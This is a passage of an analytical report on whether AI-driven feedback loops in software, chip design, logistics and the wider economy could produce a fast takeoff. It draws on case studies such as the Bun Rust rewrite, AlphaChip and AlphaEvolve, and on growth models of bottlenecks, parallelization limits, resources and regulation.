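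AI can speed up research a lot even if its time horizon on real work is short, because a researcher can give it many small jobs and combine the results. The speedup METR describes came mainly from AI helping people in this way. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence against a doubling of pace, but stronger evidence against the forecast that AI will soon run the whole research loop by itself, since it would then also have to choose the jobs.

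## Are gains in programming, chip design, engineering and logistics feeding one another now?

Rapid progress in several fields becomes a cross-field loop only if some of the benefit returns to the field where it started. Most published results cover only the first step, such as the time AI saved on a particular task. Whether the gains feed one another also depends on who used the result, how long they waited for it and how much faster they could then work.

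### Rewriting software

Some of the largest documented gains in programming come from rewriting existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from its original 535,496 lines of code into Rust. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing the new version and others looking for mistakes, while Sumner watched and corrected the process. The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. At public prices, the AI work would have cost about $165,000.

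Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew Bun well would have needed about a year. If so, AI made the work about 33 times as fast and cut the human labour about a hundredfold. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the estimate is not neutral, but a year is not obviously too long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can easily take 18 or more, because engineers keep adding features to the old version that the new one has to match. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem.

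The speedup looks smaller if we count the time before the new version reached many users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun and switched to the new version 34 days after it was ready to merge, so the whole project took 45 days. A version written by hand would have taken about 400 days if it had needed the same 34 days of checks, so by this measure AI made the project about nine times as fast.

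The Bun rewrite completed a small feedback loop, since Claude improved software that Claude Code depends on, but Claude Code benefited very little. Its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed". The new Bun ran 2 to 5 per cent faster in benchmarks and fixed 128 bugs. Sumner's team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, so AI did not free three engineers for a year of other work. The only benefit that could reach anyone outside the team was the modest improvement to Bun itself.

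GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, used AI to help rewrite the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the job took about 14.5 weeks and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, is more sceptical of headlines that credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. People also reviewed the changes, which arrived in 128 batches, so the project cost more than the AI use alone.

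Both projects suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do. Bun also had more than a million automatic checks that worked in either language. Programmers building something new rarely have such a complete way to test their work.

In early 2025 METR ran a controlled trial of more ordinary work, giving 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and deciding at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's models are far more capable, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with estimates of time saved, including at AI companies.

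### The dispute over AlphaChip

In the model with four activities, chip research counts most towards explosive growth, so chip design matters more to the cross-field loop than any other kind of engineering. Since 2020, Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to place the large blocks of a chip, such as memory, so that the wires between them are short and the layout is not too crowded. It learns by trial and error, and practice on earlier chips helps it with new ones.

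Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report growing use of AlphaChip in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A version that Google finished designing in 2020 contained 10 AlphaChip layouts, one finished in 2021 had 15, and one finished in 2022 had 25. The chipmaker MediaTek also said it had adapted the method to speed up work on its most advanced chips.

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the public version in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Goldie and colleagues objected that the early tests skipped pre-training on other chips, used a twentieth as many computing jobs to collect experience, stopped training too soon and used old kinds of chip. Cheng and colleagues later revised their study to address these objections, using Google's pre-trained model,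 running about ten times as many jobs, training for longer and adding more modern designs.

AlphaChip still did poorly. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, beat the pre-trained model on Google's own layout score in six of nine cases. On one design, annealing used about 900 processor-hours, compared with 21,500 for AlphaChip. A commercial tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases, and human experts usually beat AlphaChip on the largest designs. AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of signal delays in six cases.

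These tests are good evidence that the public version of AlphaChip is no better than the alternatives. They are weaker evidence of how the internal version performs on TPUs, because outsiders don't have those designs. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip clearly beat two leading commercial tools in a blind test at Google in 2020, but the tools' licences prevent Google from publishing the comparison. They also argue that Google would be foolish to put inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar product to defend a research paper. That is a reasonable argument that the layouts were good enough to use, but it doesn't show how much faster or cheaper the finished chips were, or whether they arrived any sooner, and the cross-field loop depends on those gains.

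The benefits also took a long time to reach users. In November 2024, the newest TPU available to the public was Trillium, whose design Google had finished in October 2022. A layout improvement made just after the design was finished would have had to wait for a later chip.

### AlphaEvolve and the next chips

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general tool, which can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score. Google's Gemini models write many versions of a program, automatic tests score them, and the system bases new versions on the best ones. By May 2025, AlphaEvolve had improved several things that Gemini itself depends on.

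| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain over Google's previous version | What the change helps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of work in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power | Everything Google runs, including AI research | Already in use for over a year |
| Code for a calculation in Gemini's training | Calculation 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Later Gemini models | Until the next training run |
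| A circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary parts removed, no figure for speed | AI that runs on the new chip | Until Google makes and installs the chip |

Gemini helped to speed up its own training code, which is a real feedback loop. But the gain was limited because the speed-up applied to only one part of training. Making a calculation 23 per cent faster saves about 19 per cent of its time, so if this shortened training by 1 per cent, the calculation must have taken up about 5 per cent of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter.

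AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a 1 per cent gain is worth about three days of ordinary progress. But a hundred such gains would multiply to a 2.7-fold improvement, close to a full year's progress. The many-field account holds only if there is a large supply of these gains and AI keeps finding them faster than people did. AlphaEvolve's results show that such gains exist, but not how many are left.

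A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google's engineers regularly used the system to help design the next TPUs. In two days, the system had found better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast store of data. Similar work had taken people months. It had also suggested an efficient but counterintuitive circuit that went into the chip. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". This is the clearest evidence of a loop between AI and chip design. Google has not said how much this improved the chips or how much sooner it will finish them.

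Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to make the loop much faster. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that they hope to cut chip design from years to weeks, and that they had raised $335 million by January 2026, with fewer than ten employees. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says a leading chip takes 18 to 36 months to design, and that the most advanced designs cost $600 million or more, with labour making up 50 to 70 per cent of the cost. These figures show how much AI could save, but Sequoia has a financial interest in Ricursive, which has yet to demonstrate savings on that scale.

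Faster design could also make chips more useful. Designers must now guess which programs people will want to run in several years. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that if AI could compare thousands of designs in weeks, engineers could fit a chip to the AI models already in use. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on a complete chip project.

Even a very large gain in chip design would not shorten the steps that follow it. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and install. If AI cut the design work to one month, the whole process would take 13 months instead of 36, making the loop almost three times as fast. Cutting design from a month to a day would then save only about one more month. To speed up the loop much further, AI would have to help with manufacturing.

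### Simulation and factories

The evidence from manufacturing is much thinner. Google DeepMind reports that the chip manufacturer Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon with light. The simulations ran several times faster, which let the company run much larger ones. Better simulations may help engineers find better ways to print circuits, so this could connect software gains to chip production. But DeepMind's page gives neither an exact speedup nor a baseline, and engineers still have to test the results on real silicon. It is unknown how much sooner a factory would produce better chips.

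Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, used the same system to run models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. One of its managers said this could let companies screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. A fourfold speedup alone would only cut four months of work to one, so the claim must depend on other improvements too. New materials might eventually lead to better chips or batteries, but only after laboratory work that simulation cannot replace.

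Electricity is another possible link, because data centres need a great deal of power and better grid planning could help to supply it. AlphaEvolve helped an AI model to find workable plans for running a power grid in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. This reported gain is in solving a calculation, and does not show that any grid has delivered more electricity or connected a data centre sooner.

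All these results come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve to businesses and has chosen its best examples. They are better evidence that AI can help in many fields than that it is already speeding up research across them.

If AI had made factories much more profitable to expand, we might expect companies to build more of them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent over the previous year, after adjusting for construction costs. Spending on warehouses fell by 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, because companies can put AI and robots into existing buildings, and construction also depends on interest rates and earlier building booms. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the boom in data centres has spread to the industries that would have to make robots and machines in a wider takeoff.

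### A shorter route is not a faster loop

The best figure from logistics has a clearer baseline. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to plan routes 10.4 per cent better than its previous ones, which were already heavily optimised. Google reports this saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

The saving is impressive as a percentage but small in distance. If 15,000 kilometres is about 10.4 per cent of the original total, the routes added up to roughly 144,000 kilometres a year, about as far as one or two long-distance lorries might drive. Companies could save far more by using the same method across whole fleets, but the savings would be hard to repeat because a route already close to the shortest possible leaves little to improve.

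Cheaper deliveries also do not necessarily speed up research. If a lorry brings a part to a chip factory an hour earlier, but engineers need six months to install the machine it belongs to, the new chips arrive hardly any sooner. Logistics would matter more to the loop if it removed a delay holding up chips or data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, names reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important constraints on expansion, and better delivery routes do little to ease them.

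Warehouse robots and supply planning could help in other ways, such as keeping fewer parts in stock or preventing shortages. These savings might raise profits and leave more money for investment. That would contribute to the economic loop, but much less directly than a better chip contributes to AI research. There appears to be no public estimate of how much warehouse robots or supply planning have sped up work on chips or data centres.

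### Who is paying for the chips

The economic loop is supposed to connect all these fields through money, and its spending side is growing quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026.

This would exceed the cash the five companies' businesses bring in for the first time. Much of that cash comes from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, so AI revenue alone cannot be paying for the expansion. Companies are making up the difference with leases, joint ventures and debt. Investors are in effect paying for chips now because they expect AI to earn much more later.

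AI companies' revenue is also growing fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI model developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. This is evidence that customers value AI, but the loop would need much more revenue to pay for itself.

Borrowing can keep investment growing faster than revenue for years, but not indefinitely. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). If that share doubled every year, it would pass 100 per cent within six years. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average about 3.6 per cent of GDP between 2025 and 2032. That would be a larger share than America's canal, railway or electrification booms took, but far less than in the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues,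 where a quarter of all output goes into computing hardware.

AI chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, so the money has not made their growth explosive. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better, but it expected this pace to slow. Both rates are still extraordinary for a physical industry.

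Some of the effects on other fields are negative. Carollo and colleagues find that data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips, so every other industry that needs them pays more. Furman argues that the extra demand also raises interest rates, which discourages investment in areas such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP since 2023–24, though AI is not responsible for all of that fall. Fields compete for money and materials as well as helping one another, and the simple growth models leave out this competition.

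### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not it later proves useful. Productivity grows only if AI then helps people produce more with the same labour and equipment. If an economy with an output of 100 starts spending an extra 1 every year on data centres that it builds itself, output rises to 101 and stays there while the spending continues. If AI instead makes the whole economy 1 per cent more productive every year, output rises to 101, then 102, then 103. Only productivity growth can keep the economic loop going, because it creates the extra output that pays for the next chips.

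Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate the building boom's effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent.

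If spending levels off at 1.6 per cent of GDP above trend, Furman expects the effect of building alone to reach about 0.45 per cent by the end of 2028 and then stop growing. This result comes from one model and understates the global effect, because imported equipment counts as output in the countries that make it. But everywhere, building data centres raises the growth rate only while the building is speeding up.

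Furman's figures leave out any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of those gains "debatable and not large". American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the rise mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most companies still use AI very little or not at all.

Large gains in particular jobs could have only a small effect on the whole economy. If AI made a tenth of all work 5 per cent more productive over two years, output would rise by 0.5 per cent, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Normal ups and downs in productivity could easily hide that. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting gains eventually. At present, though, investors' expectations mainly drive the economic loop, and there is little sign that AI has raised productivity enough to pay for its own expansion.

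### Which links exist today

The evidence is strongest for links between AI, software and computing. It becomes weaker as the loop moves into factories and the wider economy.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI to the code that trains AI | Gemini's training time fell by 1% | Measured, small |
| AI to data centre software | Google recovered 0.7% of its computing power | Measured, small |
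| AI to the software behind coding agents | Claude Code starts 10% faster | Measured, very small |
| AI to chip design and back | AlphaEvolve's circuit is in a new TPU design | In use, effect on AI unmeasured |
| AI to chip manufacturing and back | Substrate's simulations run several times faster | Plausible, unmeasured |
| AI to materials research and back | Schrödinger's models run four times as fast | Plausible, unmeasured |
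| AI to logistics and back to AI | FM Logistic has shorter routes | No return link found |
| AI to productivity to more chips | Productivity gains are small so far | Not yet visible |

Most of the measured gains are on individual tasks, so we can't put them directly into the growth equations as spillovers between fields. To let others estimate the spillover from AI to chip design, Google would have to publish how long each TPU generation took to go from first plans to regular use, how many engineers worked on it and how much they used AI. If later generations needed less time and fewer engineers for an equally large improvement, that would be good evidence of a growing link. A list of successful projects can't show this, because it leaves out the tasks where AI didn't help.

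The lack of a return link from logistics does not seriously weaken the many-field account. In the growth model, automating 17 per cent of software and chip research would be enough for explosive growth, even without contributions from other fields. Programming and chip design are also the fields where AI's gains can most clearly feed back into AI. A takeoff that grew out of today's links would therefore probably start in a small group of computing industries. It would depend on more than software, but it would involve far fewer fields than a takeoff in which every field sped up the rest.

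## What could stop the loops from closing?

Suppose a job takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work instantly. The job still takes ten days, so it is only ten times faster, and improving the AI at the work it already does would save no more time. This kind of limit could hold back research inside an AI company as well as output across the whole economy.

The factor of ten is not fixed, though, because the people who used to do the first 90 days' work can now help with the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. The speed depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. This last factor is an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the one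 in the dispute over labour and computing power. The table, calculated from the model's formula, shows how much faster research becomes if AI goes from only just worth using for some tasks to infinitely good at them.

| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

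If AI could do half the tasks perfectly, the gain would be modest at any of these values. If it could do 90 per cent of them, the speedup could still reach 27-fold even with a fairly strict bottleneck, which could be enough for an intelligence explosion if it came quickly.

The model also shows why it matters more for AI to take on new tasks than to improve at old ones. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does half the tasks, and it already gets 100 times as much done per dollar as people do. Doubling what it gets done per dollar on those tasks would speed up research by only about 6 per cent. Extending it from half the tasks to 60 per cent of them would speed up research by 43 per cent.

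### Weak links

Economists call tasks that are essential but hard to improve "weak links". William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap and people spend more of their money on whatever has not improved. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) built on this observation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which applied the idea of weak links to AI. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The human share of tasks falls towards zero, but output grows at a steady exponential rate and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income.

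This could explain a puzzle that Charles Jones (2026) raises in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Americans have been automating work for about 150 years, with engines, electricity and computers, yet growth in income per person has stayed at about 2 per cent a year.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much weak links would restrain AI. They set σ at 0.3 for the tasks that make up the economy, partly based on evidence from computing. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, because additional computing became worth less as it became more plentiful.

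If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent, because software makes up only about 2 per cent of the economy. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 19 per cent (the paper gives 18).

These calculations hold everything else constant, so they probably understate the gains. The second assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same method would give a gain of about 48 per cent. Neither calculation includes inventions that better software might bring, so both measure a one-off gain rather than a feedback loop.

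Jones and Tonetti simulate a loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines keep improving at the average pace for American business since 1950, economic growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk, Charles Jones presents a newer version in which growth is 13 per cent by 2040, and he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

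The simulations are better evidence about the speed of an explosion than about whether one will happen. In this model, growth is explosive if a measure of total feedback, Φ, is above 1. It is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the ordinary one, which is barely below the threshold. An approximate formula shows what moves it:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At 1.7 per cent, the estimate for American business, Φ is about 1. At 2 per cent, Φ would be 1.1 and growth would eventually explode.

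The automation rate is also the least reliable input. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half their estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The prediction that the explosion would be slow is more robust, since it takes decades even with a Φ of 2.

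### Which weak links matter

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, accepts much of their framework but disagrees with their dates. The author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. There would still be weak links, but they would be things like energy instead of human labour.

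The post rightly notes that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much programming, so any recent change in the pace of automation would hardly show up. But the evidence of a change comes mostly from tests of computer work, such as METR's time horizons, and the author assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because they are still spreading more than 20 years after their first successes in a 2005 race run by DARPA, an American defence research agency.

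A better reply is that some weak links lie outside the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia and rewiring a renovated building. Building more robots does not require robots that can look after children. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can reproduce themselves but consumer goods still require human labour. The number of machines can then grow very fast while consumption grows more slowly. In such an economy, the need for human kindergarten teachers would limit how much better off people became, but not how fast industry expanded. Electrical work is inside the loop, however, because every new data centre needs it.

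*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points to two other limitations of Jones and Tonetti's model. All ideas go into a single pool, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from the rest of the economy. Research also improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies can concentrate on whatever is holding them back. They have good reason to, because the work done at a weak link is scarce and therefore valuable. If a shortage of electricians delayed every data centre, a machine that could install wiring would be worth a great deal.

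High rewards do not guarantee that anyone can build such a machine. The post's author concedes that suggesting these additions is much easier than building a model that includes them. For now, Jones and Tonetti's simulations are useful for forecasting what happens if AI resembles earlier automation, but of little use for understanding a closed software loop.

### How fast AI has to take over new tasks

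Davidson and colleagues calculated their 13 per cent threshold on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. They also considered strong complementarity, where it can't. In that case, no fixed level of partial automation, even 99 per cent, leads to an explosion, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of progress.

However, automation can keep increasing. Each time AI takes over more tasks, people can concentrate on the fewer that remain, so the same number of people can support more research. Davidson and colleagues found that this can sustain the acceleration if automation raises the limit set by human work faster than new ideas get harder to find. If there are tasks that AI can never do, the acceleration eventually ends.

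Suppose that people do 40 per cent of the tasks in software research, AI does the rest at almost no cost, and σ is 0.5. Halving the human share then quadruples the research that the same staff can support. Suppose also that the return to research is 1, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research needed to maintain the same rate of progress. To keep progress from slowing, the human share must fall by at least 29 per cent with each doubling, from 40 per cent of tasks to 28, then 20, then 14. If it falls faster, progress accelerates. The table shows the rate of progress in software compared with the start, assuming that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

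| Doublings of software efficiency | Human share stays at 40% | Falls by 29% per doubling | Halves per doubling | Halves until it reaches 5%, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 32 | 2 |

In the last column, people keep 5 per cent of the tasks for ever. Progress still reaches eight times its original rate before it slows, so a lot could happen before the permanent bottleneck took effect. Jones and Tonetti's model gives a similar result for the whole economy. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, their formulas imply that income per person would still end up about 18 times today's level, even if people never got better at those tasks.

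Past growth also depended on using machines for new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their later growth in total factor productivity.

This condition is much harder to meet across many fields than in the software loop. At a decline of 1.7 per cent a year, the human share of tasks in the American economy takes about 40 years to halve. The human share of tasks in AI research seems to be falling far faster, if Tadepalli's estimate from METR's test tasks is anywhere near right. A few AI research tasks that are hard to automate could still stop the software loop, and nobody knows whether such tasks exist.

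### Ideas that have to wait for a test

Testing is a likely weak link in laboratory science. Benjamin Jones describes how researchers design a cancer drug: they identify a mutation that drives the disease, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, look for a compound that disrupts it with few side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI has become very good at predicting protein structures, but predicting them faster does not shorten patient trials.

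Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. AI raises the number of hypotheses to 20 but the number of tests only to 12. The laboratory now tests 20 per cent more hypotheses than before, but its backlog grows by eight a month. Its discoveries could rise by more than 20 per cent if it can pick the 12 most promising hypotheses to test. How much more depends on how well scientists, or AI, can predict which ideas will work.

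Science can therefore speed up even when testing is a weak link and the backlog grows. Slow tests limit gains in fields such as medicine and materials, where tests involve cells, animals or furnaces, more than they limit gains in software research. AI researchers mostly test their ideas on computers, so the main worry is a shortage of computing power for experiments.

### Too many researchers at once

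Even with plenty of chips, a company might not be able to use all its AI researchers at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that duplicating research doesn't double its output the way duplicating a factory does, because a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful things at the same time and then combine their results.

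Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort among researchers, but they don't limit how much faster research can go at a given moment if enough researchers join in. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Some steps in AI research also have to happen in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't always finish a single experiment sooner.

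Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as better simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens to the software loop then depends on how fast this technology improves. Suppose the return to research, r, is 2. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but only 1.41 times as much research is needed to keep up the same pace. If duplication is otherwise negligible, there are several possible outcomes:

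- If the number of researchers who can work usefully at once also doubles, the pace rises by 41 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, as in the standard model.
- If that number rises 1.6-fold, the pace rises by only 13 per cent, so an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises 1.41-fold, the pace stays the same and growth is exponential.
- If it rises 1.2-fold, the pace falls by 15 per cent.

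People who argue for a singularity from empirical data usually estimate r from how much research effort past progress required, and treat an r above 1 as enough for an explosion. But all four outcomes have the same r, and past data would not distinguish them because human research teams grew slowly enough for companies to find useful work for most of the new people. An r below 1 would still be evidence against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 is not enough to show that one would happen.

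AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, can read one another's experiment logs and don't need years of training. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by getting better at choosing which experiments to run. But at present, copies of one model tend to think alike, which makes a large team of them less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

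Trammell still thinks automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, and presents the constraint as a reason to doubt forecasts of its timing. Almost nobody has measured how strong the constraint is. One proposed experiment would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. It would also have to test how much the groups gain from better coordination software.

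This objection is stronger against the software loop, which would put millions of AI researchers to work on a single subject within a short time. The same number spread over hundreds of fields would have far more separate problems to work on, but they would need laboratories and factories as well as chips.

### Is the software loop five times too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the software loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about new technology, argues that each advance takes more resources than the last, and that AI companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

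The figures from Cunningham and colleagues give a shortfall of less than twofold, or about fivefold if human work is only a third of research effort. The low end of Naam's range is close to that fivefold figure. Much of the difference between a loop that is nearly strong enough and one that is far too weak comes from the relative weights given to labour and chips.

Naam also wrote, on 27 September 2026, that there were no signs of AI progress accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is a serious problem for that part of the argument, but not for the claim about the loop's strength, since staff and computing power were growing too.

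A loop that is five or ten times too weak could become strong enough in two to three and a half years if its strength doubled every year. Nobody has shown that it is growing that fast, and diminishing returns would slow its growth, but AI's contribution to research has clearly risen since 2024. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that a breakthrough could change the outlook. The estimate that the loop is too weak is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has already begun, but a weaker reason to doubt that one will happen later. It barely affects the many-field account, in which better chips and higher investment add to the feedback.

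### Resources

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, which they defined as annual growth of more than 30 per cent. The objections included regulation, scarce resources and people's preference for human work, and many of them lacked numbers. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied some numbers for production bottlenecks, and other economists have supplied some for natural resources.

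Scarce resources could limit growth because AI can multiply workers and machines but not land, minerals or energy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how severe this limit could be without preventing explosive growth, if AI could replace workers. In their model, doubling all the workers and machines would have to raise output by a factor of only about 1.6, because part of the extra output would pay for research that raised productivity further.

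Trammell and Korinek add that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, and that this share is not noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If resources kept a 5 per cent share after machines had replaced labour, technology that improved by 1 per cent a year would support growth of 20 per cent a year. With today's capital share of about a third, the same improvement supports only 1.5 per cent. Growth would settle at 20 per cent, far faster than anything in history, though a constant rate is not explosive in the strict sense.

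Resources' small share of income today is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a resource can be cheap while it is plentiful and become very expensive once everything else has multiplied. If resources were as hard to replace as tasks are in Jones and Tonetti's model, their formula implies that unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output only about 3.6-fold. The real limit is probably much higher, since engineers can often use less of a scarce material or find a substitute, but nobody has observed an economy growing at 20 per cent while its supply of land stayed fixed.

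Limited resources constrain compounding gains across many fields far more than they constrain the software loop, which by definition runs on existing chips. The ultimate resource limits seem too distant to prevent a fast takeoff from starting. A temporary shortage of electricity or memory chips is more likely to delay it.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation more seriously than most of the other objections. They thought it could prevent explosive growth, but only if governments around the world cooperated for a long time, because a country that stopped cooperating would gain a lot and training AI keeps getting cheaper.

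A fast takeoff is much easier to prevent than explosive growth at any point this century. Rules that added three years to the approval of power lines, medicines and factory robots would hardly matter by 2100, but they could stretch a two-year takeoff to five years or more. Such rules would most affect a takeoff that depends on gains across many fields, since each industry has its own regulators. The software loop faces few such rules, but it would start in a handful of companies with very large data centres, so a government could stop it much more easily than it could stop thousands of firms from making moderate improvements.

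Slow adoption is also a bigger problem for the many-field account than for the single-breakthrough one. Companies may take years to reorganise their work around AI, as factory owners did with electric motors. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. But an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready. Adoption might speed up if AI could do whole jobs, because new firms could then rely on it from the start, with no old habits to change.

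Some customers may also prefer work done by people. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that this would hold back growth much if AI could do nearly every kind of job, and the preference is unlikely to extend to chip design or steel. Their list also includes alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If companies can't trust a system without checking its work, checking limits how fast every field can advance. Unreliable systems could be especially troublesome in AI research, where an undetected mistake might pass from one generation of models to the next.

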